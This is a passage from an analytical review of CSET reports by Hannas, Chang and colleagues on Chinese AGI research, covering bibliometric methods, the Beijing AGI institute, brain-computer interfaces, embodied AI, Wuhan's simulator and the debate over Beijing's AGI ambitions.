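The authors concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously". The papers are good evidence that many Chinese scientists study abilities that a general AI would need. But they can't be used to estimate how much of Chinese AI research this work makes up, because the team discarded thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars and drones. The authors said that routine applied work overshadowed the research they were looking for.

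The team also did not run the same search for another country. Scientists everywhere publish on memory, perception and learning, and a search of American or German papers would very likely fill all 12 categories too. Without a comparison, it is hard to say how good the Chinese work is or what is distinctive about it. It is even harder to judge how close the work is to AGI, because a paper counts the same whether the research solved a problem or barely addressed it.

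One of the team's checks was partly circular. Of 20 organisations the team had singled out in 2022, 17 appeared in the new collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. The team thought this confirmed its earlier choices, but it had searched for scientists it already knew and for papers featured on institute websites, which favoured these organisations.

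The figures for Beijing also need correcting. The authors wrote that five institutions in the city account for 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection. They added up the papers from Peking University (153), the Institute of Automation (152), Tsinghua University (139), the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (104) and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (39), so a paper by scientists at both Peking and Tsinghua was counted twice. The total also rounds to 69 percent of the 850 papers in the collection.

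Such papers must be common, because 370 institutions with an average of 3.9 papers each have about 1,440 institutional credits between them, or 1.7 for every paper in the collection. Double counting is especially likely among these five, since the Beijing institute works closely with both Peking and Tsinghua. Their real share of the papers could be anywhere from 18 percent, if every paper in the sum also had an author at Peking University, to 69 percent. It is safer to say that they hold about 41 percent of the credits. Beijing is still well ahead, because the four most prolific institutions in the country are all there. Zhejiang University, in fifth place, has 61 papers.

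The authors acknowledged many of the limits. They wrote that the collection was not meant to represent Chinese AI as a whole, that outsiders could not reproduce the expert decisions behind it, and that countries usually keep strategic research out of journals. They could not read the full text of Chinese theses, but the titles suggested that these may have included a higher proportion of relevant work. They also accepted that modelling human thought might not be the quickest route to AGI, given the success of large language models. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) returned to this dispute in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*.

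### The Beijing institute and brain-computer interfaces

In May 2023 Chang and Hannas published *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, a closer study of the institute. According to CSET's summary, no other Chinese AI laboratory openly had AGI as its sole mission. Most of the organisations on the 2022 lists also do many other things.

The institute's director, Zhu Songchun, ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years. He favours what he calls "small data, big task" research, which aims to build systems that can handle many new problems after learning from little data. CSET reported that the institute had recruited some 30 leading scientists from American and British universities, several of whom had trained under US government programmes. The institute initially planned to have about 1,000 researchers.

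Zhu told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War programme to develop nuclear weapons and a satellite. A director seeking support might well say so, but the institute does have official backing. In October 2022 it began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, also wrote that the city government and the science ministry backed the institute, and called AGI a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning.

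The team left most research on brain-computer interfaces out of the 2023 study and covered it separately in *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024). The eight authors, from CSET and King's College London, examined whether Chinese scientists were developing interfaces to improve the abilities of healthy people. Two neuroscience experts independently judged an initial 1,562 papers and agreed on only 106. The team added 35 papers from other searches, followed up co-authors and references, and ended with 663 papers and 114 patents.

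They included work with a "current or potential use" in enhancement, which is a broad criterion. A better way of reading brain signals could help a paralysed patient or a healthy pilot, and the team recognised that it could not fully separate medical research from other work. Still, using two experts and an outside check improved on the 2023 study. Of 15 working scientists who won a Chinese award for interface research in 2023, 13 had written papers in the collection. The check is not perfect, because the team had started with some 50 researchers it already knew, but the collection probably includes most of the leading people in the field.

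Many of the papers were about reading brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, which is safe but gives poor signals. Far fewer involved implants. A surprisingly large number dealt with detecting emotions. Hannas and colleagues judged the research about as sophisticated as American and British work and thought it put China in a position to merge human and machine intelligence, though reading weak signals through the scalp is far from such a merger.

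The companies in the study are just as varied. NeuraMatrix, which makes implants, openly aims to merge human and artificial intelligence. BrainCo makes a bionic hand, sleep aids and a headband that monitors attention, which it introduced in a primary school in Zhejiang. Hannas and colleagues expected practical uses of interfaces, including political control, well before the technology helped anyone reach AGI.

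## Arguing that China has other routes to general AI, 2025 and 2026

By 2024 Chang thought China was serious about general AI and that its mixture of methods might give it an advantage. When Kuo interviewed her that July, she said one of the West's problems was "its attachment to the one-horse paradigm of LLMs" (large language models), which might turn out to be a dead end. "China lacks this encumbrance," she added. But she judged that China's language models, which numbered about 300 by then, performed roughly as well as Western ones. She also thought that the "small data" systems of scientists such as Zhu Songchun might one day combine with language models, which would make AGI "a real possibility".

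In 2025 she and Hannas developed this argument in three reports with colleagues. The January report covered Chinese scientists' doubts, the May report covered an experiment in Wuhan, and the December report covered robots.

### Doubts about language models

In the January report, Hannas and colleagues collected statements by leading Chinese AI scientists and found that many, including some who build language models, doubted that language models alone could reach general AI. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University, who founded the AI company Zhipu, thought that making models bigger would keep improving them for a long time, but that human-level AI also has to be "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wanted to combine language models with brain-inspired AI and with embodied AI, which learns by acting through a body or agent in a physical or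 simulated environment. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, complained that language models compute inefficiently and do not truly understand the physical world.

Zhu goes much further, comparing China's progress on language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. He thinks the models lack causal and mathematical reasoning, and that making them larger will not lead to general AI. He wants AI that sets its own tasks, guided by built-in values. Hannas and colleagues pointed out that this would also suit the Communist Party, which finds large models hard to censor. Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation is building his system from "spiking" networks, whose artificial neurons send timed pulses, as real neurons do. But of the seven scientists Hannas and colleagues discussed at most length, only Zhu and Zeng seem to want a foundation other than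 language models. The other five would add to language models or improve the way they learn.

The team then looked for the same doubts in scientific papers. They searched for work since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and language models, and found 78 papers. They discarded 15 as off topic, and their subject expert picked 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of research on the models' problems. Tang, Zhang, Zhu and Zeng each contributed to at least one of these papers, so their research fits their public statements. Several of the papers, however, are about getting more out of language models, for example by fine-tuning them efficiently or adapting them to specialist fields, and people who believe in language models write such papers too. Hannas and colleagues also acknowledged that the Chinese criticisms resemble foreign ones, and they did not show that doubt is more common in China.

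They saw a clearer difference in who pays for the research. In the United States, companies that have invested in language models dominate the field, while in China the state also supports other approaches. One of their main pieces of evidence was a set of measures on general AI that the Beijing city government issued in May 2023. Four of the five items in the relevant part concern large models, and the fifth calls for "exploring new paths", including brain-inspired and embodied AI. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also said that China must explore several routes to general AI. This is good evidence of official approval, but they gave no figures for how much money each route receives.

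They compared the situation to solar panels, where China makes at least 75 percent of the world's supply after two decades of state backing. The comparison makes the alternatives look more promising than they are, because solar panels already worked when China began investing in them and only had to be made better and cheaper, while nobody knows whether brain-inspired or embodied AI will lead to general AI.

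### The experiment in Wuhan

In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), Hannas, Chang and Chou described what they saw as a city-wide trial of another route. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" that would bring AI into Wuhan's factories, laboratories and businesses. By September 2024 the city's AI computing centre, which Chang's team had overlooked in earlier monitoring, was reportedly serving 300 companies. In November 2022 Peking University opened an institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

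The simulator is a virtual society of software agents. Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at Zhu's Beijing institute, said it contains millions of simulated people and lets officials try out a decision and see its likely long-term effects. Zhu said it could give early warnings and monitor how people move through a large city. Hannas and colleagues expected the AI to learn from the people it helped govern, and so to develop toward AGI while governing them more closely. They found it hard to imagine an outcome consistent with Western freedom of choice and expression.

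Chang and her co-authors showed that both projects exist and that their developers talk about AGI. It is less clear that Wuhan offers an alternative to large models, because one is central to the industrial half of the programme. This is Zidong Taichu, a generative model hosted at the computing centre, with a claimed 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Its developers want it to evolve in "open and complex environments". Chang and her co-authors saw this as the difference from Western models, but they relied mostly on developers, officials and Chinese news reports, and cited no tests showing that either system had become more intelligent through contact with the city.

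They also overstated the evidence of state support for the simulator. As confirmation, they quoted the 2025 funding guide of the National Natural Science Foundation of China. In the quoted passage, the foundation asks for realistic simulations in which many agents interact. This shows that the state wants such research, but the passage doesn't mention Wuhan or Zhu's project.

### Robots and other bodies

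In December 2025 Hannas and colleagues, now including Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, extended the argument to the whole country. They reasoned that a language model learns from descriptions of the world, while a robot or self-driving car can learn from the world itself. Such a machine should therefore make up fewer facts and pick up social skills from the people around it. It also has a nearly unlimited supply of data and can share what it learns with other machines. The team called these advantages theoretical.

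Many of the Chinese scientists they quoted are confident about them. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". Zhang Bo of Tsinghua expects it to raise AI to the general level. Lu Cewu and Wang He, who work on embodied AI in Shanghai and Beijing, see large models' lack of physical interaction as a bottleneck on the way to AGI. The neuroscientist Pu Muming predicted more modestly that humanoid robots would be the most active field for the next five to ten years, and suggested using a language model as the robot's brain.

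The government's plans are mostly about industry. In March 2025 Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in his annual work report for the first time. The city of Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 aims to put about 10,000 embodied robots to work and create an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion). A city can meet targets like these without getting any closer to AGI. Some official documents do mention AGI, such as a 2024 guide to grading embodied systems, which makes it the final stage.

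Many of the companies building robots for places such as factories, offices and shopping malls use large models. The Shenzhen company Digit lets buyers of its humanoid robot choose which language model runs it. China's industry ministry recommended a robot "brain" based on large models in 2023. In practice, embodied AI in China is often a robot run by a language model.

The team also counted papers from January 2022 to September 2025 that had a phrase such as "embodied AI" in the title or abstract and at least one author in China. Tsinghua had 43, Peking University 26, Zhejiang University 17 and Beihang University in Beijing 16. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Science and Technology of China had 15 each. Nine of the top twelve institutions are in Beijing or Shanghai.

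These are small numbers for almost four years. Output rose steadily from the middle of 2023 and peaked in the second quarter of 2025, but some of the growth may come from roboticists adopting a fashionable term for work they were already doing. The authors linked an earlier, temporary rise in the first quarter of 2023 to the opening of new centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but their own timeline shows that the Beijing centre opened that November, after the rise.

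Near the end of the report, which is subtitled "A Path to AGI", they conceded that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI", a point they credited to Max Riesenhuber, their co-author in January. They could not tell how much of the research would speed up AGI and how much would only produce better robots, or how well skills learned in simulation carry over to real surroundings.

### Is China pursuing AGI?

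Other writers were meanwhile presenting China as having avoided America's obsession with AGI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu argued this in the *New York Times* in the summer of 2025. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Kevin Frazier made a similar argument. In a commentary listed on Chang's staff page, CSET agreed that American companies concentrate too much on language models. But it objected that China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI", and is pursuing AGI and practical applications at the same time.

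Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke took the opposite view in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). They argued that Beijing mainly wants AI to strengthen the economy and move it beyond cheap exports, and that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority. They saw no sign of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They also said that American companies use the supposed race to lobby against regulation.

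Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers consider current AI a promising but probably inadequate step toward AGI. Chang and her co-authors had found similar doubts among scientists. Chang's group concluded that China was looking for another route to AGI, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that it was in no hurry. Both conclusions may be right, because a government can fund long-term research without racing to finish it.

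Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology for many industries rather than AGI. He acknowledged that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. But Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan thought that government policy and shortages of chips and capital had led Chinese developers to concentrate on efficiency, adoption and physical uses. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, also described China as preoccupied with adoption and state control.

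Johnson makes the fullest case on the other side, arguing that the Chinese government treats advanced research and wide use of AI as inseparable. His local evidence is strong and includes Beijing's measures, a three-year plan for general AI in Anhui province, and a Shanghai programme of April 2025 that names embodied and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of AGI. He has to interpret more at the national level, where he finds an ambition for AGI in a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping that did not use the term and in the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025. However, the plan's main numerical targets are for adoption to reach 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to the LessWrong post *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*.

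In spring 2023, the Politburo called for the development of general AI, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic agrees that this was the first such call by China's top leaders. Earlier in the dialogue, the sceptic points out that a state "megaproject" in AI had come to only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

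China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, encourages innovation in multimodal, agentic, embodied and swarm intelligence and calls on the country to explore paths to general AI, in language much like that of Chang's reports. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The plan supports the authors' reply that China pursues both, and makes it hard to maintain that Beijing has no interest in AGI.

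The five-year plan's mention of general AI does not show that Beijing is in a hurry. The newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* observes that the phrase "exploring pathways" implies no early date and no confidence in any particular method. The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* complains that the subject gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, the plan's priority is using AI across the economy.

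The meaning of the Chinese term is an old question. In their joint interview with Kuo, Hannas and Chang said that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the term interchangeably with "AGI", often adding the English abbreviation in parentheses. "Both sides are talking the same endgame," they said. A translator at CSET nevertheless rendered it as "general purpose AI", on the grounds that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI that need not resemble human thought. The translator referred readers to the 2022 report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues for a fuller discussion. Since people who read Chinese professionally disagree about the term, the wording of the Five-Year Plan alone cannot settle whether Beijing means AGI.

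### How the claims have held up

In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues wrote that language models had no explicit mechanism for reasoning, and that there was "no theoretical basis" for expecting one to emerge as the models got better at predicting the next word. They considered OpenAI's o1, which works through a question in steps before answering, an improvement that didn't solve the underlying problem. They thought such systems might be good enough for cover letters and travel itineraries.

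This judgement has held up poorly. In July 2025, six months later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Both scores were high enough for a gold medal.

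Zhu's statement that language models lack mathematical reasoning is therefore no longer tenable, and the report's broader claim about reasoning is much weaker. One possible reply is that text prediction alone did not produce this ability, since developers now give their models a great deal of further training. But the report warned that companies building on language models might be taking the wrong approach, and that approach has worked well for mathematical reasoning.

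Their other criticisms have held up better. Experts can check a proof step by step, so this success does not show that language models have stopped making things up on subjects where no such check exists. It also does not show that the models can learn from a few examples, keep learning after training, handle unfamiliar objects or understand other people. The January report counted continual learning and the transfer of skills between tasks as part of general AI, and the December report added social and emotional intelligence.

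China has also done well on the route that Chang thought might be a dead end. In April 2026 Chan estimated that China's best models were several months or more behind the American ones. He added that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share them. This fits the authors' view that China backs several approaches, but it does not support their suggestion that the less conventional ones may put it ahead.

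Robots provide a more direct test of the December report. According to Chan, the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and embodied AI is a major priority of the new Five-Year Plan and a target of a $138 billion state venture fund. The report was right about the official enthusiasm and the speed of production. But if having more robots leads to more intelligent AI, the effect had not yet given China the lead. The Chinese carmakers Xiaomi and NIO were still experimenting with humanoids on their assembly lines, and Chan credited American companies with the best general-purpose models for controlling robots and with the lead in self-driving cars.

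The way Chinese robots learn also differs from what the authors had in mind. Chan told the committee that local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots. This is closer to collecting text for a language model than to having a machine learn from its own experience. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expected planners to bet heavily on robots and humanoids, and warned that success was not guaranteed.

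Chang may yet respond to these developments. On 22 July 2026 her staff page at CSET listed nothing later than the December 2025 report.
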